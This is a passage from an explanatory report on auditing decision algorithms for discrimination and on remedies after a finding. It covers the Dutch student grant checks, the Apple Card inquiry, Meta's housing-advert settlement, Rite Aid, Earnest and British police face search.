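For the formula, the cause was fairly clear. In 2014, 63.3 per cent of grant recipients on basic vocational courses had a non-European background, compared with 13.2 per cent at university. Students with a non-European background also more often lived near their parents. They were older on average, which lowered their scores because the formula scored younger students higher, but this was not enough to cancel out the effects of education and distance.

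Distance also counted twice, because the formula gave more points to students living near their parents and officials then had instructions to look for these same students. In 2014, students registered in the same postcode as their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit.

Other instructions may have contributed. For example, officials did not send inspectors to student houses, which would reduce checks on any group that lived there more often. Officials could also see students' names. Algorithm Audit found no indication that individual prejudice caused the bias, but its assignment did not include establishing how the bias arose in manual selection, so the audit did not explain the stage that seems to have contributed most. Auditors could investigate this stage by giving officials old files with the names removed or exchanged and seeing whether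 they choose different students.

### Finding affected groups without data on origin

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* tests whether software could have found the affected students without the data from Statistics Netherlands. The method, called hierarchical bias-aware clustering, starts with all students in one group. It repeatedly splits the group in which the outcome varies most into two, each made up of students with similar characteristics. The outcome here is whether a student was rated high risk. The method keeps a split if both new groups are large enough.

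Software that searches for groups with different outcomes will find some by chance. The researchers therefore used 80 per cent of the data to form the groups and the other 20 per cent to test the differences. They also set a stricter threshold for the tests because they were testing several groups. The method produced three groups from the 2014 data.

| Typical students | Number | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
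|---|---|---|---|
| At university, living far from parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| In higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| In vocational education, living closer to parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The last group would have given an auditor a good reason to ask who these students were. But this was an easy test, because the software formed groups using the same three characteristics as DUO's formula and so largely reproduced it. The researchers still needed the national statistics to show the connection with migration background. They also left out 34,050 students with an unknown risk score, about 38 per cent of whom had a non-European background.

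The method could be more useful for a complicated model with hundreds of inputs, where nobody can tell by inspecting it who gets high scores. The researchers present it as a starting point for human experts, because it cannot establish unlawful discrimination. Several of them work for Algorithm Audit, which develops the software, so an independent test on another system would be valuable.

### Hearing those affected and publishing the results

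Algorithm Audit's workshops included DUO's staff but no students. The ministry spoke to students only after the government had apologised. It wrote to about 5,000 people whom DUO had checked, and 83 of them came to eleven meetings, according to Ministerie van OCW's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, a November 2024 letter to parliament. Some said they had felt defenceless against the government. DUO began revising its guidelines for inspectors as a result.

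The eighty-three people could describe how inspectors behaved, which does not appear in the selection data, although they cannot represent everyone DUO checked. Hearing some of them at the start would have given the auditors a reason to examine the visits as well. An auditor can hear such accounts safely by taking statements confidentially and asking for case numbers to compare each account with the file.

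One strength of the Dutch audit is that both of Algorithm Audit's reports are public, as are the statistics and the code for the main analysis, so other researchers can check the calculations. Algorithm Audit showed DUO interim versions of its first report for comment. This is a good way to correct factual errors, but the auditor should keep control of the conclusions and ideally publish the organisation's comments too.

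### The Dutch government's response

On 1 March 2024, before data on students' origin were available, the government apologised for indirect discrimination. It relied on PwC, which had used neighbourhood statistics and thought it likely that DUO checked people from areas with many residents of migrant origin more often than their risk profile justified. Algorithm Audit considered such statistics too unreliable for its own measurement, but the later data supported the minister's decision. Waiting for the most accurate figures would have delayed the apology by at least two months.

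On 29 October 2024 a court in Overijssel ruled that DUO could not use evidence from a home visit against a student, because DUO had obtained it through a discriminatory selection process. The next month, the minister announced that DUO would reverse all fines and repayment demands from 2012 to June 2023 resulting from this process. He expected this to affect about 10,000 students. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* gives the cost of the compensation plan as €61 million.

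The minister acknowledged that some students who had deliberately misused the grant would also get money back. He argued that DUO had no lawful evidence against any of them and could not collect new evidence about where a student had lived years earlier, and that acting without waiting for each student to sue would also be cheaper. Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering OCW 2026* (2026), a letter to parliament from June, still reported on the progress of the reversals.

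### The Apple Card inquiry

In 2019, Apple Card customers complained that women received lower credit limits than their husbands. New York's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, examined the issuing bank's decisions, reportedly on nearly 400,000 applications from New York, and announced in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

The regulator used two kinds of evidence, according to Chien and colleagues. For each person who had complained, the bank could identify the factors behind its decision, such as income, debts, missed payments and credit score. The regulator also used regression analysis, which estimates how much one characteristic matters when others are held constant, and concluded that the lending policy would not produce a disparate impact.

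With so many applications, investigators were unlikely to miss a gap by chance. If half the applicants were women, a difference of even half a percentage point in approval rates would be hard to attribute to chance. The inquiry is therefore good evidence that the bank did not treat women in New York worse, on average, than men with similar finances during the period examined.

Explanations of individual decisions are weaker evidence. DUO could have explained each student's score by their course, age and distance from home. Every explanation would have been accurate, but the formula still discriminated indirectly.

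The explanations a regression can rule out depend on the factors it holds constant. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women, and approves 80 per cent of applicants with a high credit score and 40 per cent of those with a low one, regardless of sex.

| Applicants | High score | Low score | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 400 | 640 | 64% |
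| Women | 400 | 600 | 560 | 56% |

An auditor who holds the credit score constant in a regression will find no difference between men and women, even though the bank approves 80 fewer women. That result is correct for testing whether the bank treats men and women with the same score alike, but it doesn't show whether using the score disadvantages women without adequate justification. If women tend to have lower scores because household accounts are in their husbands' names, the auditor needs to examine the score itself. Similarly, the gap in DUO's scores would have almost disappeared if Algorithm Audit had held education, age and distance constant.

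Lenders have a better argument for using credit history than DUO had for using type of education, because past repayment helps predict future repayment. It is therefore often reasonable to hold credit history constant. But the inquiry could not rule out every gap caused by credit scores, or establish that no less discriminatory alternative existed. Its findings also don't automatically apply to other states or later versions of the model. American lenders generally don't ask about sex, so investigators may have to infer it from first names, which tends to make any difference between men and women harder to detect.

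### What legal investigators need from researchers

Chien and colleagues call this difficulty with credit scores cascading bias, because one system's score becomes an input to the next. They list it among five gaps between academic research on fairness and the needs of legal investigations. Tenants in Massachusetts sued the screening company SafeRent partly because its score relied on credit histories. They argued that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and the company settled. Chien and colleagues know of no established method for tracing how much of a disparity between groups comes from each score in such a chain.

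Courts generally want evidence that a disparity is statistically significant, large enough to matter, and caused by a particular practice. Someone claiming compensation also has to estimate the loss, such as how a refused mortgage affected a family's wealth years later. Researchers, however, often compare models using a single fairness measure, and many treat the four-fifths rule as if it were the legal test.

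Academic methods also tend to depend on having all the data, but a company under investigation may have kept poor records or may withhold some. Suppose hiring software rejects 200 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women at an early stage, and recruiters then interview a quarter of the remaining applicants of each sex. If the company supplies only the recruiters' records, investigators will see an interview rate of 25 per cent for both sexes. Among all applicants, the rate is 20 per cent for men and 15 per cent for women. Before analysing any stage, investigators should therefore ask how many people entered and left each one.

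Investigators still face missing data on race and sex, and they lack efficient ways to find a less discriminatory alternative. Chien and colleagues found their 15 cases through legal databases and web searches, and acknowledge that many others are not in any searchable record. Their study therefore shows what problems investigators meet, but not how common each one is.

### Who should carry out the audit?

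| Auditor | Independence | Skills | Legal powers | Access to code, data and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Independent of the company, but exposed to changes in government policy | Strong in law, often short of technical staff | Can usually demand records and impose penalties | Potentially full, if it knows what to ask for |
| State auditor | Chooses its own subjects, separate from the agency it examines | Strong on management and safeguards, less often on fairness statistics | Can examine public bodies, but usually only recommends changes | Good inside government, limited in private companies |
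| Paid private auditor | Depends on the client for fees and often for the assignment | Can be very strong | None beyond its contract | Whatever the client allows |
| Researchers | Independent, unless they need the organisation's permission to use its data | Strong in statistics, less so in law | None | Public data, or data they negotiate |
| Civil society and journalists | Independent, though campaigners may favour one conclusion | Good at finding people affected, mixed technically | Can request public records, complain or sue | Often limited to documents, leaks and interviews |

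An internal audit team has the easiest access. But according to *Can AI be Auditable?*, outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as credible, and organisations rarely share the results. DUO tried to make its own investigation more credible by appointing an outside director and a council to comment on the work (*Intern Onderzoek CUB*, 2024). These appointments help, but the agency still controls the records.

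The student grant case needed several kinds of auditor. Journalists drew attention to the problem, and Algorithm Audit had the statistical skills to measure each stage, but only a regulator or a court could make a binding decision that DUO had broken the law. The Dutch data protection authority published its finding on 11 November 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. Computable reported that the authority found no objective justification for DUO's criteria, which made its processing of students' data discriminatory and unlawful.

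Civil society organisations can also question the limits of the official inquiry. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) concludes that DUO's profiling discriminated on the basis of socio-economic status as well as race. This matters to vocational students of Dutch origin. They also got higher scores, but the Dutch equal treatment act does not cover discrimination based on type of education.

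For a serious incident, it is probably best for a regulator to define the legal question and obtain the records, then give independent specialists access to analyse them. A regulator working alone may not have enough statisticians, and specialists working for the organisation being audited may never get to ask whether it broke the law.

### Trade secrets

Companies often refuse to disclose code or training data because a competitor could copy them. Government agencies worry more that people will learn how to avoid detection. Both concerns are legitimate, but they usually justify controlling access rather than preventing an audit.

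Algorithm Audit worked on DUO's own platform and never held copies of DUO's documents. A company could similarly let auditors inspect a model in a secure environment under a confidentiality agreement. This protects the data, but an auditor who loses access when the contract ends cannot check a disputed finding later. The regulator or a court should therefore keep a sealed copy of the material the auditor inspected.

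If auditors cannot see the code, they can submit test cases and compare the results. This may be enough to prove a gap between groups, but the cause is harder to find without the code. The company may also give auditors a different version from the one it used on real applicants, which they can detect by comparing the test results with past decisions. Public bodies can avoid much of the problem by demanding the right to audit in their contracts, as Canada's federal government does.

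DUO's three criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and court judgments, but the discrimination stayed hidden because nobody had compared the results by origin. Algorithm Audit found no evidence that MPs, journalists, lawyers or campaigners had warned DUO about possible bias in the criteria. DUO's experience also gives little support to the fear that publishing criteria makes fraud checks useless, since its checks kept finding far more misuse than random checks did.

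### Auditors paid by the organisations they audit

An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to avoid upsetting it. New York City's hiring audits suggest this is a real risk, because one auditor there had never published a failing result.

DUO hired Algorithm Audit, which still published very damaging findings about it. But a client can influence an audit without changing its results, for example through the assignment and the evidence it provides. DUO decided what the assignment covered and supplied the documents and staff. The most useful safeguard may therefore be to have someone other than the client write the assignment, and to let the auditor extend it if the evidence raises questions outside it. Algorithm Audit could then have investigated why officials selected so many students with a migration background.

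Changing who pays auditors can also make their reports more accurate. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In the experiment, some factories were assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid those auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

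A regulator could do the same for algorithm audits by charging companies a levy and assigning auditors from an approved list. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. Algorithm audits are also harder to repeat than pollution measurements, because two honest auditors may choose different fairness measures. The regulator would have to specify the main comparisons in advance and keep the data so a second auditor could run the same calculations.

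## What should follow a finding of discrimination?

The right response depends on how much harm the system does and whether it can be corrected and still be useful. Stopping a system protects future applicants but does nothing for people it has already treated unfairly. A correction can also have side effects, or be dropped when nobody is checking. Meta met every target for housing adverts that the US government checked in 2024, but outside testers found that its correction made adverts reach fewer people. British police chiefs ordered a correction to a biased face-search system, then withdrew it a month later because it gave officers fewer leads.

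### Choosing a response

A regulator or organisation can combine several of these responses.

| Response | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Serious harm is continuing and a tolerable substitute exists | The substitute may discriminate too, or delay everyone's decisions |
| Changed cut-off | The scores are useful, but the cut-off produces too many errors for one group | Users lose results and want the old cut-off back |
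| Changed model | A particular input, target or set of training data causes the gap | The new model opens a gap for another group |
| Withdrawal | The system works too badly for its purpose, or nobody can fix it | Staff return to unrecorded judgement |
| Redress | The system has already harmed people | Nobody can tell exactly who lost out |
| Penalty | The organisation ignored warnings or broke a clear duty | The amount is too small to matter |
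| Supervised continued use | People need the service, and the supervisor can measure the gap | The supervisor measures the wrong thing or leaves too early |

A new cut-off for everyone is legally safer than a separate one for each group, because using separate cut-offs can itself be direct discrimination. Changing the model is better when the auditors know the cause of the discrimination, as with the American health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness.

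Redress is difficult when the discrimination was indirect. The recruitment software in the earlier example forwarded 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women. At the men's rate, another 120 women would have reached a recruiter, but nobody knows which of the 820 rejected women they would have been. The employer could rescore the old applications with a corrected model and invite the women who now pass. If the jobs have gone, it could compensate all 820 women for a lost chance of about 15 per cent (120 divided by 820), assuming that the whole gap was unlawful. The Dutch government avoided such calculations by reversing every fine and repayment demand that resulted from its discriminatory student grant checks.

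### Comparing models on accuracy and disparity

Before deciding how to change a model, someone has to find out whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. In American employment cases, once an applicant has shown a disparate impact and the employer has shown that the practice serves a business need, the applicant has to prove, to win, that the employer could have used a less discriminatory alternative without undue hardship. European courts ask a similar question when they examine whether a practice was necessary.

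A search usually starts by training many candidate models with different inputs, settings or penalties for treating groups differently. The table shows an invented example in which a lender tests five models on the same 10,000 past borrowers.

| Model | Correct predictions | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| In use | 80.0% | 12 points |
| A | 80.1% | 8 points |
| B | 79.7% | 5 points |
| C | 76.0% | 2 points |
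| D | 79.0% | 9 points |

The lender has no good reason to keep its present model, because A is at least as accurate and has a smaller gap. It can discard D, which is worse than both A and B on each measure. B makes 40 more mistakes than A but cuts the gap from eight points to five. C makes 370 more mistakes than B and cuts the gap by another three points. Statisticians call A, B and C the Pareto frontier, because no other model does better than any of them on one measure without doing worse on the other. A court still has to decide whether B's accuracy is close enough to that of the model in use.

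Anyone who tries hundreds of models will find a few that look good by luck. The lender should therefore compare the finalists on data not used in the search.

### What an auditor can establish with small models

Rejected applicants can rarely carry out this search because they lack the money, expertise and data to train a model like the employer's. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the frontier for a large model by training only small ones.

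Their method relies on a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a model's performance changes with its size and the amount of training data. It measures performance by loss, a penalty for inaccurate predicted probabilities, so a lower loss is better. The gap, Δ, is the difference between two groups' average scores. If a model has *N* adjustable numbers (parameters) and learns from *D* examples, the lowest loss it can achieve at a given gap is roughly

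$$\text{loss}(\Delta) = C_1 + \frac{C_2}{N^{C_3}} + \frac{C_2}{D^{C_4}} + h(\Delta)$$

The function *h* gives the frontier its shape. Writing *u* for *C*<sub>7</sub> − Δ, it is

$$h(\Delta) = -C_5\left[C_6\ln(1-u) + (1-C_6)\ln u\right] + \frac{C_5}{2}\left[\frac{C_6\,u}{1-u} + \frac{(1-C_6)(1-u)}{u}\right]$$

Because *h* contains neither *N* nor *D*, more parameters or more data lower the whole curve without changing its shape. We can therefore find the shape for a large model by using small ones.

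The claimant needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and the approximate size of the contested model and its training set. She trains small models with different penalties for the gap between groups, and plots each one's loss against its gap. The lower edge of these points is the frontier for small models. She then fits the formula's seven constants to this frontier and puts in the company's *N* and *D*. Seven good models could be enough, though more would give a better estimate.

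For example, she might train models with 10,000 parameters to challenge one with a million. If the term for model size is 2/√*N* and both sizes are trained on the same amount of data, the term falls from 0.020 to 0.002, which lowers the frontier by 0.018. Her small models have a loss of at least 0.508 when the gap is five points, so the formula predicts 0.490 for a large model. If the company's model has a loss of 0.490 and a gap of 12 points, the company could probably have built a model with the same loss and less than half the gap.

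Cen and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 artificial people, each described by 20 numbers and belonging to one of two groups. They trained models of several sizes at 100 penalty settings, three times each. With a single set of constants, the formula described the frontiers for the different sizes well, though not perfectly. It worked even though one of its assumptions, that people's characteristics are unrelated to their group, was false for this data.

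This is promising but still far from proof in a real case. Cen and colleagues used no real data, and they found that several different sets of constants fitted about equally well. Those sets could produce different results for a much larger model, and the method gives no margin of error to show how far apart the results might be.

They describe the method as conservative because there are almost certainly better models than the ones the claimant manages to train. But they suggest that she might draw the curve below all her points, since the true frontier can't lie above them. She would then be comparing the company's model with models that nobody has built, which makes the method less conservative.

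Two of the definitions could also create legal problems. Equal average scores do not guarantee equal selection rates. If half of one group scores 0.9 and half scores 0.1, while everyone in the other group scores 0.5, both averages are 0.5, but a cut-off of 0.6 selects half the first group and nobody from the second. The formula also allows a model to use a person's group as an input, which an American employer generally can't do with race. Some models on the frontier might therefore be unlawful for the employer to use.

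A court may also want to see an actual alternative, not just evidence that one exists. Cen and colleagues suggest that the estimate could then support a request for access to the company's model and data, which is probably its best use at present. A better rule would require the company to search for alternatives before launch, because it already has the data and computing power.

### Meta's settlement over housing adverts

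The US government's 2022 settlement with Meta, which owns Facebook, is the most detailed public example of supervised continued use. It came nearly six years after ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans. The government's complaint also covered Meta's own algorithms, which could show an advert mainly to one group even if the advertiser had not asked for that. The case was the Justice Department's first about algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination.

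Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to stop targeting housing adverts with a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. It also agreed not to offer housing advertisers targeting options directly related to race, sex or other protected characteristics. The penalty was $115,054, the most the act then allowed, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. Meta's revenue that year was about $117 billion, or roughly the amount of the penalty every half minute. The heavier burden on Meta was having to build a new system and let a court supervise the results until 27 June 2026.

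The Variance Reduction System, as Meta (2023) calls it, tries to make the people who see an advert resemble those who could have seen it. It begins with the eligible audience, meaning people who fit the advertiser's choices and have seen any advert on Meta's services in the past 30 days. People who see more adverts count for more. The system then compares each group's share of this audience with its share of the advert's impressions, the number of times the advert appears on someone's screen. The difference, which Meta calls variance, is

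$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g \left|\,\text{eligible share}_g - \text{actual share}_g\,\right|$$

If men and women each make up half the eligible audience but men receive 40 per cent of the impressions and women 60 per cent, the variance is (0.1 + 0.1)/2, or 10 per cent. Moving a tenth of all impressions from women to men would remove it.

Meta moves impressions by changing the advertiser's bids. Whenever it has space for an advert, it holds an automatic auction and gives each competing advert a value:

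$$\text{value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated chance of a response} + \text{quality score}$$

Say a housing advert has a bid of 10, an estimated chance of 0.02 and a quality score of 0.1. Its value is 10 × 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.30, so it loses to a rival worth 0.35. If men have seen too few of the housing adverts, the system might multiply the bid by 1.3 for a viewer whose profile suggests that showing them the advert would reduce the imbalance. The value rises to 0.36, and the advert wins. The part of the system that makes this choice receives only a summary of the viewer's profile and the latest variance figures, not the viewer's recorded sex or estimated race.

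Users report their own sex, but Meta has to estimate race from surnames and postal areas. It assigns someone to a racial group only if the estimated probability reaches 50 per cent, which can make racial gaps look larger or smaller than they are. It also adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

### The targets and the reported results

In January 2023 Meta and the Justice Department agreed how many adverts had to stay within a variance of 10 per cent and how many within 5 per cent. The targets rose in three stages that year, then stayed the same. *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's figures, gives the results for May to August 2024. Each percentage in the table is a share of housing adverts.

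| Measure | Target, 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all eight targets. Because the targets for race were lower, nearly one in five housing adverts could exceed a variance of 10 per cent without breaking the agreement.

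Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, and the Justice Department approved the choice. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each advert, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. It could not check those totals against records of individual users. Instead, it created ten million artificial users and 10,000 artificial adverts to test Meta's sampling and race estimates. It also treated adverts with doubtful data as failures, and Meta still met every target. These checks are good evidence that Meta calculated its results correctly, but weaker evidence that the totals it supplied were accurate.

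### What the targets missed

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system without Meta's help in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta’s Ad Delivery*. They ran 36 pairs of identical adverts, labelling one of each pair as a housing advert so that Meta would apply its correction. The adverts were for other things, such as golf, hair products and university courses, because leaving the label off a real housing advert would have broken Meta's rules. Each ran for a day on a budget of $20. The researchers built the audiences from North Carolina voter records, which include race, and arranged them so that a viewer's location indicated their race.

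Half the pairs measured differences by race. In all 18 of these, variance was above 10 per cent without the correction and below 10 per cent with it, falling below 5 per cent in 15. Differences by sex were mostly small even without the correction.

These figures probably overstate how well the system works. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they used the average result of the corrected adverts as the baseline, and those adverts will tend to be close to their own average. But the shift in who saw the adverts does not depend on the baseline. Black users received about 60 to 65 per cent of the impressions for the hair product advert without the correction, and 43 to 44 per cent with it.

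On average, corrected adverts reached 9.8 per cent fewer people, and reaching each thousand people cost advertisers 12 per cent more. Because the adverts reach fewer people overall, the shares can become more equal even if nobody in the group that was missing out sees more housing adverts than before, an outcome researchers call levelling down.

The settlement didn't rule this out, because its targets covered only the shares. It also counted impressions instead of people, so in an example from Imana and colleagues, showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal.

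Each advert also counted equally, however many impressions it received. Imana and colleagues examined nearly 33,000 political adverts, which they expected to vary in size as housing adverts do. The largest 19 per cent received 79 per cent of all impressions. Since 19 per cent of housing adverts could miss the target for race, Meta could in theory have left most impressions uncorrected and still met the target. There is no evidence that it did this, and its results were slightly better for adverts with more than 1,000 impressions.

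These faults were avoidable. The researchers also tried splitting an advert's budget. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less. A better settlement would have counted people, set separate targets for large and small adverts, and required that corrections not reduce an advert's total reach.

Meta voluntarily extended its system to job and credit adverts, but these had no public targets. When the researchers labelled the hair product advert as a job or credit advert, Black users still received 55 to 60 per cent of the impressions, not much less than without correction. Legally binding targets seem to be why the system worked better where they applied.

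### After June 2026

Court supervision was due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced an extension or a final assessment, or said whether the system is still running. The department's page on the case was last updated in January 2025, and the latest report it lists covers mid-2024. A Meta help page archived by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that records changes to companies' terms, still referred to special advert categories and rejected housing adverts in September. This suggests that Meta still has separate rules for housing adverts, but it does not show how Meta delivers them.

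An outsider could find out by repeating the paired tests. At $20 an advert, 36 pairs would cost $1,440 in advertising. The settlement could have required Meta to pay for such tests for several years after supervision ended.

### Rite Aid and Earnest

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition to alert staff to suspected shoplifters, as it had done in some stores from 2012 to 2020. Chien and colleagues summarise the allegation that false matches were especially likely for Black, Latino, Asian and female customers. According to the FTC, staff followed, searched or publicly accused people because of wrong matches, and Rite Aid had not taken reasonable steps to test the system's accuracy.

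The FTC's order of December 2023 banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. If Rite Aid later used a similar system, it would have to test the system regularly and stop using it if the company could not control the risks. Rite Aid disputed the allegations. The order did not fine the company or require it to compensate people whom staff had wrongly accused.

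Massachusetts let the student loan company Earnest keep lending under a $2.5 million settlement, which the state's attorney general announced in July 2025. The attorney general alleged, among other things, that one of Earnest's lending models put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that Earnest had not tested its models for discrimination. The company agreed to set up a system for overseeing and testing its models, and to report to the attorney general. No court decided whether the allegations were true.

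The difference between these remedies makes sense. A shop can operate without face recognition, and a false accusation is a serious harm that better results next year won't undo. A lender has to assess applicants, and stopping the model could make decisions slower or less consistent. The alleged fault was also easier to isolate in Earnest's case. Earnest could retrain its model without the college's default rate and compare the two versions on accuracy and disparity, whereas Rite Aid would have had to show that a system with no record of adequate testing worked at all.

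Neither case shows much about whether the remedy lasts. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so it will never have to meet the conditions for using such a system again. Earnest sends its reports to the attorney general, so outsiders will learn the results only if someone publishes them.

### When a correction costs the user results

British police can compare a picture of a suspect with millions of custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software that makes these comparisons for the Home Office, the interior ministry. At one setting, when the person was not in the database, the software wrongly suggested a match in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9 per cent.

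In December 2025 the Guardian and the newsroom Liberty Investigates reported that the National Police Chiefs' Council had raised the similarity score needed for a match after police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024. The change greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

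The higher setting removed three quarters of the possible matches, but that figure doesn't show how many of them were right. Of every 100 searches, 42 no longer produced a match. The change saved officers a lot of wasted work if 40 of those would have pointed only to innocent people, but it did real harm to victims of crime if 30 would have included the right person. The police could have estimated how many were right by running old searches with known answers at both settings.

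The Home Office argued in its defence that trained staff check every possible match before anyone acts on it. That reduces the danger, but the Court of Appeal had already found such checks insufficient in *Bridges*. Officers also consider more innocent Black women as suspects because there are more false matches for Black women.

The better solution was to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. In December 2025 the Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm, which independent tests had found could be used without significant bias. It said the algorithm would be evaluated early in 2026. But for more than a year after the reversal, forces had kept using a setting that their leaders knew was biased.

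The organisation that gains from a system's results should not be able to reverse a correction on its own. A regulator could require the organisation to show how many correct results it loses because of the correction, how many false ones the correction prevents and what alternatives it has tried. The correction would stay in place until the regulator agreed to reverse it. The EU's market surveillance authorities will have powers to order corrections, but someone still has to notice if a user quietly restores the old setting.

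### When close supervision can end

A fixed end date for close supervision, like Meta's, is easy to administer but gives the organisation a reason to wait for that date. It would be better to end close supervision only when the organisation has met conditions set at the start.

After correcting the system, the organisation should show, on new data from real use, that the gap has stayed within a stated limit. A test on the data used to design the correction isn't enough, and neither is the absence of an alarm. In Amsterdam, the bias in the city's welfare model reversed during the pilot. Suppose the limit is two percentage points and the system now flags 10 per cent of each group. The organisation needs about 2,800 people from each group for a four in five chance of showing, at the usual 5 per cent error level, that the gap is below the limit. With 200 people from each group a week, that takes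 14 weeks. If a gap of one point remains, it takes more than a year.

The supervisor should repeat the measurement in a later period and check that the correction hasn't made the service worse for everyone or moved the harm to another group. For Meta, that would have meant counting how many people in each group saw housing adverts, as well as comparing each group's share of the audience.

A new model, cut-off, supplier or purpose should lead to another audit, even after supervision has ended. If the organisation makes a major change just before supervision is due to end, the supervisor should stay until there are enough results from the new version.

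Finally, the organisation should have looked for the people it harmed and offered them redress. Switching to a fair model doesn't restore the benefits people lost under the old one. The supervisor should ask how many people the organisation identified, how many it reached and how many it paid. If the retail chain has contacted only 300 of the 820 women its software rejected, it should have to explain what it has done to find the other 520.
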